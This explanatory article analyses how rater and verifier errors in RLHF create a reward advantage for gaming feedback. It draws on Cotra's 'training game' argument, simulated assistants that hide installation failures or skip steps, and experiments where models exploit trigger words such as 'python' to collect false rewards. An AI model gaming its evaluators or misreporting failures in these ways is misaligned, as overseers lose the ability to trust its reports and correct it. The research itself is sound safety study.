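# Rater error and the incentive to game human feedback

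## Training on human ratings, and the two ways to earn them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on the judgements of raters, people who score or compare the models' outputs. Developers use it for goals that are hard to write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a good summary. Training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent, so if raters regularly approve of some kind of bad work by mistake, training tends to produce more of it. Researchers in AI safety disagree about how much this matters when the raters are careful and mostly right.

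### How the training works

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure into three steps, which developers repeat in rounds or run side by side. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next.

First the model produces outputs and raters judge them. For a chatbot, a rater often sees two conversations and picks the better one, which is easier than writing an ideal reply.

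Next, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. It takes an output and returns a number. When the ratings are comparisons, a standard formula turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two outputs into a probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible.

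The last step is reinforcement learning. The model produces new outputs, the reward model gives each one a score, called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts far from its earlier behaviour.

Training uses a reward model because people cannot read every output. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours in a podcast interview recorded in March 2023 that raters look at only a small fraction of a model's actions, while the reward model supplies the reward every time. The reward model therefore extends the raters' judgements, including their mistakes, to outputs that no person has seen. If raters tend to prefer a confident tone, a reward model that fits their choices well will also score confident outputs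 higher.

On many tasks, an automatic verifier replaces the human rater. The verifier may be an answer key for a mathematics problem, a test suite that runs a piece of code, or another AI model that judges the output. Verifiers are fast and cheap to run, and developers now rely on them heavily for mathematics and programming. Much of the experimental evidence about gaming also comes from verifiers, because researchers can count or deliberately introduce a verifier's mistakes far more easily than a person's. Human mistakes may follow different patterns, so these results apply only partly to human raters.

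Raters and verifiers can err in either direction. A false positive is bad work that they accept, as when a teacher gives full marks to a history essay without noticing that the pupil invented the best quotation. A false negative is good work that they reject, as when an online quiz marks "1/2" wrong because its answer key lists only "0.5". In the interview, Cotra gave a programming example of a false positive. A model copies the test cases into its code, so that the code handles only those cases. The tests pass, and the developers reward a program that does not work.

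Some human errors come from haste. Casper and colleagues note that raters often earn a fixed sum per item, which gives them a reason to cut corners, and that different raters can make the same mistake. Other errors come from the limits of what raters can see. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using ratings from people who watched flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of toward the object, because the raters could not tell the difference in a flat image.

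### Two strategies with almost the same reward

The hand earned good ratings without doing the job. A model can earn good ratings in two ways. In the task strategy, it does the task as its designers intend, as well as it can, and reports the result truthfully. In the rater-satisfying strategy, it produces whatever the rater will score highest. Both strategies produce the same work and earn the same reward unless a rating mistake would give different work a higher score.

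A model can follow the rater-satisfying strategy without any insight into its raters. The system controlling the hand need not have known that anyone was watching. Training reinforced the movements that scored well, and those happened to be the deceptive ones. A more capable model might deliberately look for ways to deceive its raters, a possibility discussed in an influential essay from July 2022.

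### Cotra's argument

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do the desk work of a scientist. Alex receives an image of a computer screen and produces keystrokes. It first learns to predict and imitate, then is trained by reinforcement learning on tasks ranging from mathematics puzzles and games to software and business advice. Much of the reward comes from human judgement, though the evaluators sometimes defer to an automatic measure such as a game score. Cotra assumes that this method is enough to produce a model that can advance science on its own, that Magma moves as fast as it can, and that it takes only the obvious safety precautions. She calls the scenario simplified and, in its exact form, very unlikely.

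She argues that by the end of training, Alex would understand in detail how its training works, including the psychology of the people who rate it. She compares Alex to a literature student who knows well how a professor's politics affect the marks.

Her plainest examples involve evaluators with false beliefs. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, and Alex had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably have earned more reward by hiding or softening this than by reporting it. She asks the reader to imagine the same training done by plantation owners in the American South before the Civil War, or by people who deny climate change. She adds that it would be very surprising if the engineers at a modern company had no comparable errors of their own. In each case, the evaluators make both kinds of rating mistake on the same question. They reject a true answer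 and accept a false one, so Alex gets more reward for being dishonest.

Such cases show that these situations can exist, but not how often a model would meet one in training, and the historical examples stand out because later generations can see the error. Cotra also lists milder opportunities, which would presumably be more common. Alex could present itself as more hardworking or thoughtful than its behaviour warrants. It could also improve the parts of its work that people notice while making the parts they do not notice worse, for instance by making a supply chain cheaper to run day to day but more fragile in a rare crisis. She does not regard this as a catastrophe in itself, since employees and advertisers do similar things all the time. Her larger worry, that the same strategy would lead Alex to seize control once people can no longer supervise it, requires further steps.

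Cotra calls Alex's strategy "playing the training game". Alex makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible, and knowingly disregards what its designers want whenever that gets it more reward. This is the deliberate form of the rater-satisfying strategy. Cotra claims that straightforward honesty can at best tie with it, and only if Magma makes sure that training contains no situation in which Alex could realise that dishonesty or manipulation would raise its reward. If even a few such situations remain, Alex gets the most reward overall by behaving well in general while watching for them.

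Given the definitions above, this is nearly true by definition, because a strategy that departs from honest work only where something else earns more reward cannot earn less than honest work. The claim does depend on the model's skill, since a model that misjudges its raters will sometimes try a deception that they catch, and it can then earn less than an honest model would. Cotra's argument is about a model that seldom makes this error. For such a model, no improvement in the ratings can make honesty earn more than the alternative, and in her *Appendices* she argues that better raters would merely change the people whom Alex has to please. If the two earn the same, something other than reward has to favour honesty for it to prevail.

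Cotra makes a claim about which behaviour training selects and leaves open what the model values. When she writes that Alex is "incentivized" to play the training game, she means only that this behaviour would earn more reward than the alternatives. She treats whether training would find that behaviour as a separate question, though she believes it would. Alex might care about reward, or training might have given it quite different motives in ways too complicated to predict. It might even care about helping people, and she points out that a model with that goal would still earn the most reward by playing the game. Her argument therefore depends on training responding to small differences in reward, not on models valuing reward.

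### Yudkowsky on regular errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made a related claim a month earlier in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, his numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In item 20, he writes that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". A reward model is trained to predict ratings, and the best prediction includes the mistakes people will make. A perfect reward model therefore gives extra points to exactly those outputs that people overrate. Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not remove the problem, because the reward model only becomes better at reproducing the errors.

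Cotra's argument requires raters to make some regular errors that a model can learn. If their errors were purely random, the model would have no way to shape its output to cause them.

Yudkowsky also claims that perfectly maximising the reward people assign would kill them. That conclusion depends on other items in the list, such as his point that a powerful system can also get high ratings by deceiving or replacing the people who give them. The observation that raters make regular errors doesn't depend on that conclusion. But regular errors aren't necessarily frequent. An error that can be described in one sentence might affect half of all tasks or one in a million.

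In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about item 20, one participant asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. The other agrees that small errors are harmless if the ratings are roughly right everywhere, but replies that in many situations human ratings are nowhere near what people actually want. The questioner is not fully satisfied, and recalls a measure that failed in an ordinary situation. At twenty, they decided to maximise the number of pages they read per day, which led them to read lighter and easier books.

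Any figure for rater accuracy is ambiguous. Raters who are right 99% of the time might make occasional mistakes on every type of task, or they might be consistently wrong about one type that makes up 1% of the total. The average is the same in both cases, but a model can reliably exploit the errors only in the second.

### The case that small errors do not matter

Even so, the advantage of exploiting rater errors may be too small to affect training. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 tasks worth one point each, and raters can be fooled on one of them. If honest work fails on that task, a model that does every task honestly earns 9,999 points, and one that also exploits the error earns 10,000. The gap is 0.01%. Ordinary improvement at the tasks changes the reward by far more than this, and scores in reinforcement learning vary from one attempt to the next, so the gap could easily have no effect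 on the model. On this view, Cotra is right that honesty cannot earn more than exploiting errors, but this makes no practical difference.

Another reason for optimism is the order in which a model learns. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra attributed this view to people who think training leaves some "slack" for mistakes. A model begins training less capable than its raters, who catch most of its early attempts at deceit. It may learn a general disposition to be honest, which then persists after it becomes able to fool them. Similarly, a child who sometimes gets away with taking sweets may be caught often enough to learn that going behind people's backs does not work. The questioner in the dialogue also argues that human feedback reinforces a mixture of doing what looks good and doing what is good, and that some of the latter should survive in the model.

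Cotra reported that others find even one error in 10,000 alarming, because a dishonest model can exploit it and an honest one cannot, and because nobody knows how to get the error rate that low on complicated tasks when the model is much smarter than its raters. She thinks it rash to count on training to favour honesty when honesty predictably earns lower ratings. But she called the matter very unclear and sketched an experiment that could inform it. Researchers would train a model that starts out weaker than its rater and later overtakes the rater in some respect. They would repeat this with a rater who never errs while the model is weaker, one who errs once in 10,000 cases, and one who errs in 1% of cases. They would then compare how the model behaves after it has overtaken each rater. In early 2023 she knew of little work of this kind.

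Both sides can accept that honesty earns at most as much reward as the strategy of satisfying raters. They disagree about how much more reward the rater-satisfying strategy earns, given the mistakes raters actually make, and how large that advantage must be before training moves a model toward it.

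## How rating mistakes become a reward advantage

The reward advantage, Δ, is the average reward of the rater-satisfying strategy across all training tasks minus that of the task strategy. It can be calculated from the raters' mistakes with simple arithmetic.

### Value and error

Suppose each output has a true value, meaning the score its designers would give it if they knew everything relevant about it. An actual rating is then the sum of two numbers:

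rating = true value + error

The error is positive when a rater overrates the output and negative when the rater underrates it. When a reward model supplies the reward, its score replaces the rating, and the error also includes the model's mistakes in predicting how people would rate the output.

A strategy's average reward is the average true value of its outputs plus their average error. Subtracting the task strategy's reward from the rater-satisfying strategy's gives

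Δ = (average error on rater-satisfying outputs − average error on task-strategy outputs) − true value given up

The true value given up is how much worse the rater-satisfying work really is, on average. It cannot be negative, because the task strategy already does the work as well as the model can.

For example, a model might write travel plans that raters mark out of ten. For one difficult trip, an honest plan deserves a 6 and gets a 6. A glossier plan that includes a nonexistent train connection deserves a 4 but gets a 9. Because the rater overrates the glossier plan by 5 points, the model earns 3 more points of reward for a plan that is 2 points worse. If such an opportunity arises on one task in 50, and the model takes it but works honestly on the rest, the average reward advantage Δ is 3/50, or 0.06 points per task.

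The same calculation works whenever the two strategies differ only at exploitable mistakes, the rating errors that a model can bring about:

Δ = frequency of exploitable mistakes × average reward gained at each

If a model could fool its raters on one task in 10,000 and gain one point each time, its average reward advantage per task, Δ, would be 0.0001. Δ would be the same if the raters' mistakes were 100 times as common but each gained the model only a hundredth of a point.

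Only differences in error matter. Raters who give every output an extra half-point raise both averages equally, and Δ stays at zero.

Δ also does not measure harm. Cotra expects the opportunities a model finds to include "quick fixes" such as diet pills and subprime loans, which appeal to people immediately but hurt them more later. A model that recommended something similar might gain a fraction of a point from raters who overlook the later harm. If that harm were a hundred times larger and raters still overlooked it, their error and the loss in true value would grow by the same amount. These changes cancel, so the model would earn the same small gain for doing far more damage.

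Some readers dispute splitting a rating into true value and error. In the comments on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, the dialogue about Yudkowsky's item 20, one commenter reports having proved theorems about this split with Drake Thomas. According to the commenter, if extreme true value is easier to reach than extreme error, selecting ever harder for high ratings keeps producing more true value, even though the ratings are wrong. Another commenter objects that the split suggests every rating contains some true value plus a little noise. This commenter argues that one could call the difference between any two unrelated measures "error", and the outputs that score highest on one measure would then mostly have large errors. The first commenter concedes that the theorems make a strong assumption, that value and error are independent.

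The formula for Δ doesn't need that assumption. It holds however value and error are related, because the error is defined as whatever remains after subtracting the true value. For the same reason, the formula cannot show whether the errors are large or small. The commenters' exchange does matter for interpreting a positive Δ. A model can earn extra reward from raters' mistakes and still do valuable work, since most of the travel plans in the example are honest.

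### Failures that the rater cannot see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out a version of this sum for raters who see only part of what a model did. They split a rater's error into overestimation and underestimation, neither of which is ever negative. On average, the work then looks to the rater as though it has this value:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

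Rater error lets a model look better without doing better work. The model can increase the rater's overestimation, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation when it makes the model look better overall. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the rater and does not imply that the model intends to deceive. The model can also reduce the rater's underestimation by drawing attention to good work that the rater would have missed. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification when it lowers the true value of the work.

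If a strategy looks best to the rater but isn't, it provably makes the rater overestimate more, underestimate less, or both, compared with a truly best strategy that does not look best. This is because its work looks better but is actually worse. The proof assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and not on chance.

In their main example, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log of the results. The assistant can attempt the CUDA installation normally, in which case any error appears in the log, attempt it with a command that suppresses error messages, or skip it. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the step or hid a failure.

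A rater who thinks hidden failures are unlikely assumes the silent log means a step was skipped, which the rater considers less bad than a failed step. The assistant then does best by suppressing errors, because it still gets full credit for successes and avoids blame for failures. If the rater is suspicious enough, the assistant no longer gains by doing this. Lang and colleagues calculated how suspicious the rater must be, and in their simulations the assistant's behaviour changed at exactly that point.

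Their other example involves NumPy, a programming library whose installation leaves no message in the log if it succeeds. A rater who assumes that a silent log means success gives the same credit whether or not the assistant installed anything. When a simulated rater was 90% confident in that assumption, the assistant learned to skip the installation. When the rater was only 10% confident, the assistant learned to print a long, detailed log to prove it had done the work, although the rater would have preferred a successful installation with a silent log.

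The raters in these experiments were simulated, and the assistant had only a handful of possible actions. The experiments confirm the arithmetic but do not show how often real raters make such mistakes. Lang and colleagues also describe a case they call unrealistic, in which the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the model tends to behave. Such a rater would discount silent logs by the right amount, so the average rating would equal the average true value and there would be no advantage.

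### Accepting or rejecting the work

In many training tasks, raters either accept the work, for a reward of 1, or reject it, for a reward of 0. Let s be the share of tasks that the model solves, and c the rate at which raters accept correct work.

On the remaining tasks, the model has only a failure to hand in. A plain failure looks like what it is, such as an unfinished proof with a note saying where it breaks off. A dressed-up failure looks like success, as when the proof passes over the gap with "it clearly follows that". Raters accept plain failures at rate f0 and dressed-up failures at rate f1. The two strategies earn

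task strategy: s × c + (1 − s) × f0

rater-satisfying strategy: s × c + (1 − s) × f1

The reward for correct work is the same in both, so it disappears when one subtracts:

Δ = (1 − s)(f1 − f0)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model solves 90% of its tasks and raters accept 98% of correct work. They also accept 5% of plain failures, perhaps through haste, and 25% of failures made to look correct. The task strategy earns an average reward of 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.887, and the rater-satisfying strategy earns 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.907. Δ is therefore 0.02, or two extra acceptances per 100 tasks.

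Out of 1,000 tasks done honestly, these raters reject 18 correct answers and accept 5 failures, so they are right 97.7% of the time. If better instructions stopped them from rejecting correct answers, their accuracy would rise to 99.5%, but Δ would still be 0.02. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to Δ. The advantage depends on how much more often raters accept failures when the model makes them look correct. If they accepted failures at random, f1 would equal f0 and there would be no advantage.

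Harsh raters can also give the rater-satisfying model an advantage. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a failure is worth 0, the raters underrate the honest model's work by 0.013 on average and overrate the rater-satisfying model's work by 0.007. The rater-satisfying model therefore gains the same 0.02 advantage without giving up any true value, because its failures are worth 0 whether or not they satisfy raters.

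The formula assumes that the model detects its own failures. If it doesn't detect an error in a proof, it will present the proof confidently under either strategy, so the failure adds nothing to Δ. If the model detected only half of its failures, Δ in the example would fall to 0.01.

The rater-satisfying strategy still solves every task it can. Raters accept 98% of correct answers but only 25% of failures made to look correct, so faking an answer the model could have got right would lower its average reward by 0.73. In this example, the two strategies behave identically on 90% of the tasks. Failures are more common on harder tasks, which is one way Δ can grow.

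### Wrongly rejected answers

A false negative can also contribute to the reward advantage, but only together with a false positive, as in Cotra's example of the medieval Church. If raters reject the correct answer and every other answer, the model gains nothing by changing what it says. Cotra adds that a company might have to train its model not to offend customers. The customers' mistaken beliefs could then affect the reward as well.

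Let q be the share of all tasks on which the model knows the true answer but the raters expect a false one. They accept the true answer at rate a and the false one at the higher rate b. The full formula is then

Δ = (1 − s)(f1 − f0) + q(b − a)

Suppose that 1% of the tasks are like this, and that raters accept the true answer 10% of the time and the false one 90% of the time. This adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 to the Δ in the previous example, bringing it to 0.028.

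Unlike disguising a failure, this lowers the average true value of the model's work, by 0.01, because the model had a correct answer and handed in a wrong one. The original formula gives the same result. The average errors of the two strategies now differ by 0.038, and subtracting the 0.01 of lost true value leaves 0.028.

### Ratings that are close everywhere

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, John Wentworth, answering Eli Tyre's questions, concedes that small errors are harmless if the ratings are roughly right everywhere. This claim can be made precise.

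Suppose that no rating of any output is off by more than some amount e. The rater-satisfying strategy gains the most if raters overrate its work by the full e and underrate honest work by the full e:

reward of the rater-satisfying strategy ≤ its true value + e

reward of the task strategy ≥ its true value − e

Subtracting gives Δ ≤ 2e − true value given up, so Δ cannot exceed 2e. If no rating on a ten-point scale is off by more than 0.1, the advantage is at most 0.2 points per task. Since Δ is never below zero, the true value the model gives up cannot exceed 2e either.

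*MMLA* (2026), which proposes a design for AI systems that learn with the help of a memory, proves a similar bound for a system that estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate. If every estimate is within e of the truth, the chosen action is at most 2e worse than the best one. If the best action beats every alternative by more than 2e, the system always picks it. Applied to ratings, this means that small errors cannot stop a model from choosing honest work when it is clearly better than every alternative.

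Wentworth links the need for ratings that are close everywhere to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. He thinks this happens because people use the measure in situations where it no longer matches what they want, not because it is slightly imprecise.

The approximation does not have to be good quite everywhere. Wentworth notes that it can sometimes be worse for bad outcomes that it also rates as bad. A rater who scores a terrible essay 0 when it deserves 2 has made a large error, but no strategy that seeks high scores would produce that essay. Errors matter when they raise an output's score above that of honest work, or lower the score of honest work. Tyre adds that some situations are too unlikely to matter. But he grants that powerful AI will meet situations nobody predicted, so in practice the approximation has to be good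 nearly everywhere.

Human ratings rarely meet this condition. In the accept-or-reject example, if a rating is the chance that raters accept a piece of work, e is at least 0.25, because raters accept 25% of dressed-up failures and should accept none. The bound is then at least 0.5, although the actual Δ is 0.02. The bound is so loose because it would hold even if the model could exploit the worst error on every task, while in the example the model fails only one task in ten. Once raters accept a false answer 90% of the time, the bound is at least 1.8, which is useless because two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot differ by more than 1.

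The speakers disagree mostly about how far off human ratings are. Wentworth argues that they can be very far off, using people's judgements of their own happiness as evidence. He says that queues took up 95% of his day at a theme park but make up perhaps 30% of his memory of it. He also recalls that people greatly underestimate how much a long daily commute will affect them. These examples make it plausible that people make large errors, even about matters they know intimately. They do not show how many training tasks would give a model a chance to exploit such an error, and Δ depends on that number as much as on the size of the error.

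### Ratings that are close on average

Developers cannot check every output that a model might produce. They can check a sample and calculate the average rating error, but a low average does not guarantee that the error is low on outputs outside the sample. The sample consists of outputs that the model produces now, and training changes what it produces.

Suppose the model in the accept-or-reject example starts out dressing up only 1% of its failures. Raters accept 5% of plain failures and 25% of dressed-up ones, so a developer who audits the failures will find that raters accept 5.2% of them overall, almost the same as the rate for plain failures. If training then teaches the model to dress up all its failures, raters will accept 25% of them. The raters are no worse than before, but the model now produces only the kind of failure that they wrongly accept more often.

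Early in the dialogue, Tyre describes how this could happen without any plan. Raters discourage the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss, so the missed ones accumulate. He considers breaking the cycle by asking people to score a fixed set of descriptions, taken from sources such as fiction and news reports, so that the ratings never depend on what the model does. But developers would still use those scores to build a reward model, and he concludes that the AI would learn to game the reward model instead.

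Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how misleading a reward model's low average error can be. They studied best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses to the same prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Like reinforcement learning, this favours high-scoring responses, more strongly as N grows, but it doesn't change the model itself. They measured the reward model's accuracy by its average squared error on the model's responses before selection.

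Suppose a reward model scores responses from 0 to 1 and is correct on every kind except one, which the language model writes once in 10,000 attempts. That kind is worthless but scores 1, so the average squared error is only 1 in 10,000. Someone who takes a single response will almost never get the bad kind, but someone who generates 10,000 and keeps the highest-scoring one has about a 63% chance of getting it, which is the chance that at least one appears in the batch.

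Huang and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the loss in true value grows roughly with the square root of N. Generating 100 times as many responses can therefore make the loss about ten times as large, even though the reward model's average error has not changed. A larger N also makes the batch more likely to contain an excellent response, so quality can rise before it falls. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with one reward model rose and then fell as N grew, while the chosen answers had high scores. Huang and colleagues warn that developers may have no way of knowing where the decline begins for a given prompt.

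Low average error still offers some protection, provided the model does not move far. An inequality that Huang and colleagues use in their proofs makes this precise. Let ε be the square root of the average squared error on the original model's responses. A new strategy's average error is then at most

√C × ε

where C measures how heavily the new strategy favours responses that the original model seldom gave. If the new strategy always gives a response that the original model gave once in 100 attempts, C is 100, and the average error can be up to ten times ε. For a response that the original model gave once in 10,000 attempts, it can be up to 100 times ε. This resembles the 2e bound, except that the limit loosens as the model moves away from its earlier behaviour. Huang and colleagues also designed a selection method that discourages such movement, and proved that, with its settings fixed,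 generating more responses cannot push the loss past a set limit.

These worst-case results show that a reward model with a low average error can still lead to a large loss, but a typical reward model may not have its errors in the most damaging places. Guarantees for reward models often assume that the kinds of output being judged do not change. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives an error bound under this assumption, then proposes weighting some of the original comparisons more heavily to correct for the change that training brings.

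Tyre suggests that enough examples might solve the problem. If an AI learned from a trillion descriptions of happy situations, including many strange ones, it might form a concept of happiness that was right in every respect that mattered. He compares this to enclosing a region rather than hitting an exact point. Wentworth agrees that the AI would probably learn something like the human concept, and thinks it would do so even without labelled examples. But wherever people's ratings differ from what they want, the AI would get more reward by pursuing high ratings than by pursuing happiness. He attributes this gap, Δ, to the ordinary ways people misjudge what is good for them.

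Developers can collect new ratings as the trained model's behaviour changes, to correct a reward model that has mispredicted how people would rate unfamiliar outputs. However, the new ratings would still contain the raters' own mistakes.

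## Which mistakes a model can exploit

As the accept-or-reject example showed, mistakes that are equally likely on plain and disguised failures add nothing to the reward advantage, Δ, so a high error rate may overstate the incentive to satisfy raters instead of doing the task. A low error rate may understate that incentive, because some mistakes that are rare at first have a cause that the model can reproduce, and training can make them common.

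In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some other feature of the question or answer, such as its format. A clerk who mistypes one mark in ten, whatever the answers look like, makes random errors. A model can learn to cause or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

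### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts bad work at rate a and rejects good work at rate b, whatever the work looks like. Good work then earns 1 − b on average and bad work earns a, so good work leads by

J = 1 − a − b

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, good work receives an average reward of 0.9 and bad work receives 0.2. The difference, J, is 0.7, and statisticians call it Youden's index. Disguising a failure doesn't increase its average reward, so Δ is zero.

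This changes only if J falls below zero, which makes the verifier worse than a coin toss. Wrong answers then receive more reward on average than correct ones, so a model that can solve a share s of its tasks gains an average of −sJ per task by deliberately getting those tasks wrong. For example, if a and b are both 0.6, J is −0.2, and a model that can solve half its tasks gains 0.1 per task.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J means for training. They studied GRPO, a widely used algorithm in which the model writes several answers to the same question. Answers that earn more than the group's average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are bad. In their simplest version, p changes at the rate

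−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the rewards vary. Every term except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, bad answers become rarer and, given enough training, disappear. At zero, training has no direction and the model merely drifts. Below zero, bad answers spread until they take over. Rad and colleagues' summary is that noise affects the "rate" of learning and not its "fate", provided J is positive.

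The equations also show that the last errors can take a very long time to remove. Training for ten times as long eventually makes bad answers about 100 times rarer if the verifier never rejects good answers, but only about ten times rarer if it rejects some. If the model gives only bad answers at the start (p = 1), p never changes, because training cannot reinforce a good answer that the model never gives.

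Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding errors to the rewards for Python programming problems and training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba. Accuracy on unseen problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But training lasted for only two passes through the problems, and runs with errors could finish with much lower accuracy than runs without them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

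In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested how much noise a larger model could tolerate. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. With rewards reversed on 40% of problems, a and b are both 0.4, and J is 0.2. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed. A model cannot exploit these reversals as long as it cannot tell which problems they affect.

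A positive J does not guarantee good results in practice. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, tolerated noise much less than the Qwen models. According to Gupta and Joshi, its training collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, even though J was 0.4. The pattern of the reversals can matter too. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole problems because they thought scattered reversals would do little lasting harm. But Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of rewards in whole groups lowered it by less than 2.

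Some of the Qwen model's jump from 5% to 72% may come from recalling familiar problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that a closely related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did suspiciously well on MATH-500 because its earlier training data contained the problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved that model, but random or incorrect rewards produced little or no gain. This doesn't refute Lv and colleagues' finding, because their rewards were right more often than wrong.

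These exceptions concern how well a model learns, and in none of them does the noise reward it for disguising its failures.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira and colleagues studied what happens when a model can learn to cause the errors. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a computer can check exactly. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which solved roughly 20% of the sums at first and about 90% after training with a perfect verifier. They then added a different error to the verifier in each run and recorded both the rewards it gave and the model's true accuracy.

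The table shows each model's accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
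| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

*Source: Egashira and colleagues.*

Delay means that the model learns more slowly but ends up at a similar level. The term understates the effect in one of the runs with random errors, where OLMo finished 13.5 points below its result with a perfect verifier.

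Systematic false negatives also mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected a common formula layout, the model stopped using that layout and then learned to do the sums. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models technically exploited a mistake, since they changed their answers only to satisfy the verifier. But they still had to get the sums right to earn any reward, so their accuracy improved.

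False positives did more damage because they removed that requirement. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50 of 500. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so an algorithm that learns by comparing the rewards of different answers had almost nothing to learn from. Accuracy plateaued, as shown in the table.

The runs with "Certainly" and "python" offered the same reward advantage, because in both a model that fails 80% of its sums could get full reward for every failure by adding one word. If the verifier rejects failures without the word, the formula for accept-or-reject tasks gives a starting Δ of 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.8 in both cases. Here too, Δ does not measure harm, since Qwen ended at 64.3% accuracy with one word and 0.6% with the other.

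The initial value of J did not predict the outcome either. Egashira and colleagues observed total collapse even when the initial false-positive rate was very low and J was therefore close to 1. Rad and colleagues' analysis gives the direction of learning at each moment, and they note that the error rates may change during training. A model that learns to cause false positives raises the false-positive rate, which lowers J.

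### Why one word stalled training and another ruined it

The models learned a whole way of answering that went with the rewarded word, rather than just adding the word to their usual answers. "Certainly" introduced ordinary worked solutions, most of them correct. "Python" came with imitation code, followed by an arbitrary number that the model presented as the code's output.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger, the feature that causes a false positive. They took the correct reward for each answer, subtracted the average for all answers to the same question, and divided by the standard deviation. They then averaged the results over the answers containing the trigger.

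Suppose a model writes four answers to a question and only one is right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer a score of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. If a phrase appears in the right answer and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage on this question is about +0.58. If the phrase appears only in a wrong answer, its conditional advantage is −0.58. A positive value means answers with the phrase tend to be better than the model's other answers, and a negative value means they tend to be worse.

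Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-token phrase (a token is a word or piece of a word). Two phrases with almost the same negative conditional advantage had opposite effects. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers before training, and the model learned to repeat its instructions over and over instead of solving the sum, so its accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of answers, and the model stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy, close to normal. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare. Accuracy ended at 68% with "to the result", which appeared in 12.1% of answers, and at 72% with "add the first", which appeared in 5.1%.

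Rewarding a phrase also reinforces whatever usually comes with it, so it matters whether the phrase is correlated with right or wrong answers. If the phrase usually comes with correct working, the model continues to work correctly, but training does little to improve it once the phrase alone earns full reward. If the phrase usually comes with a habit that leads to wrong answers, training teaches the habit.

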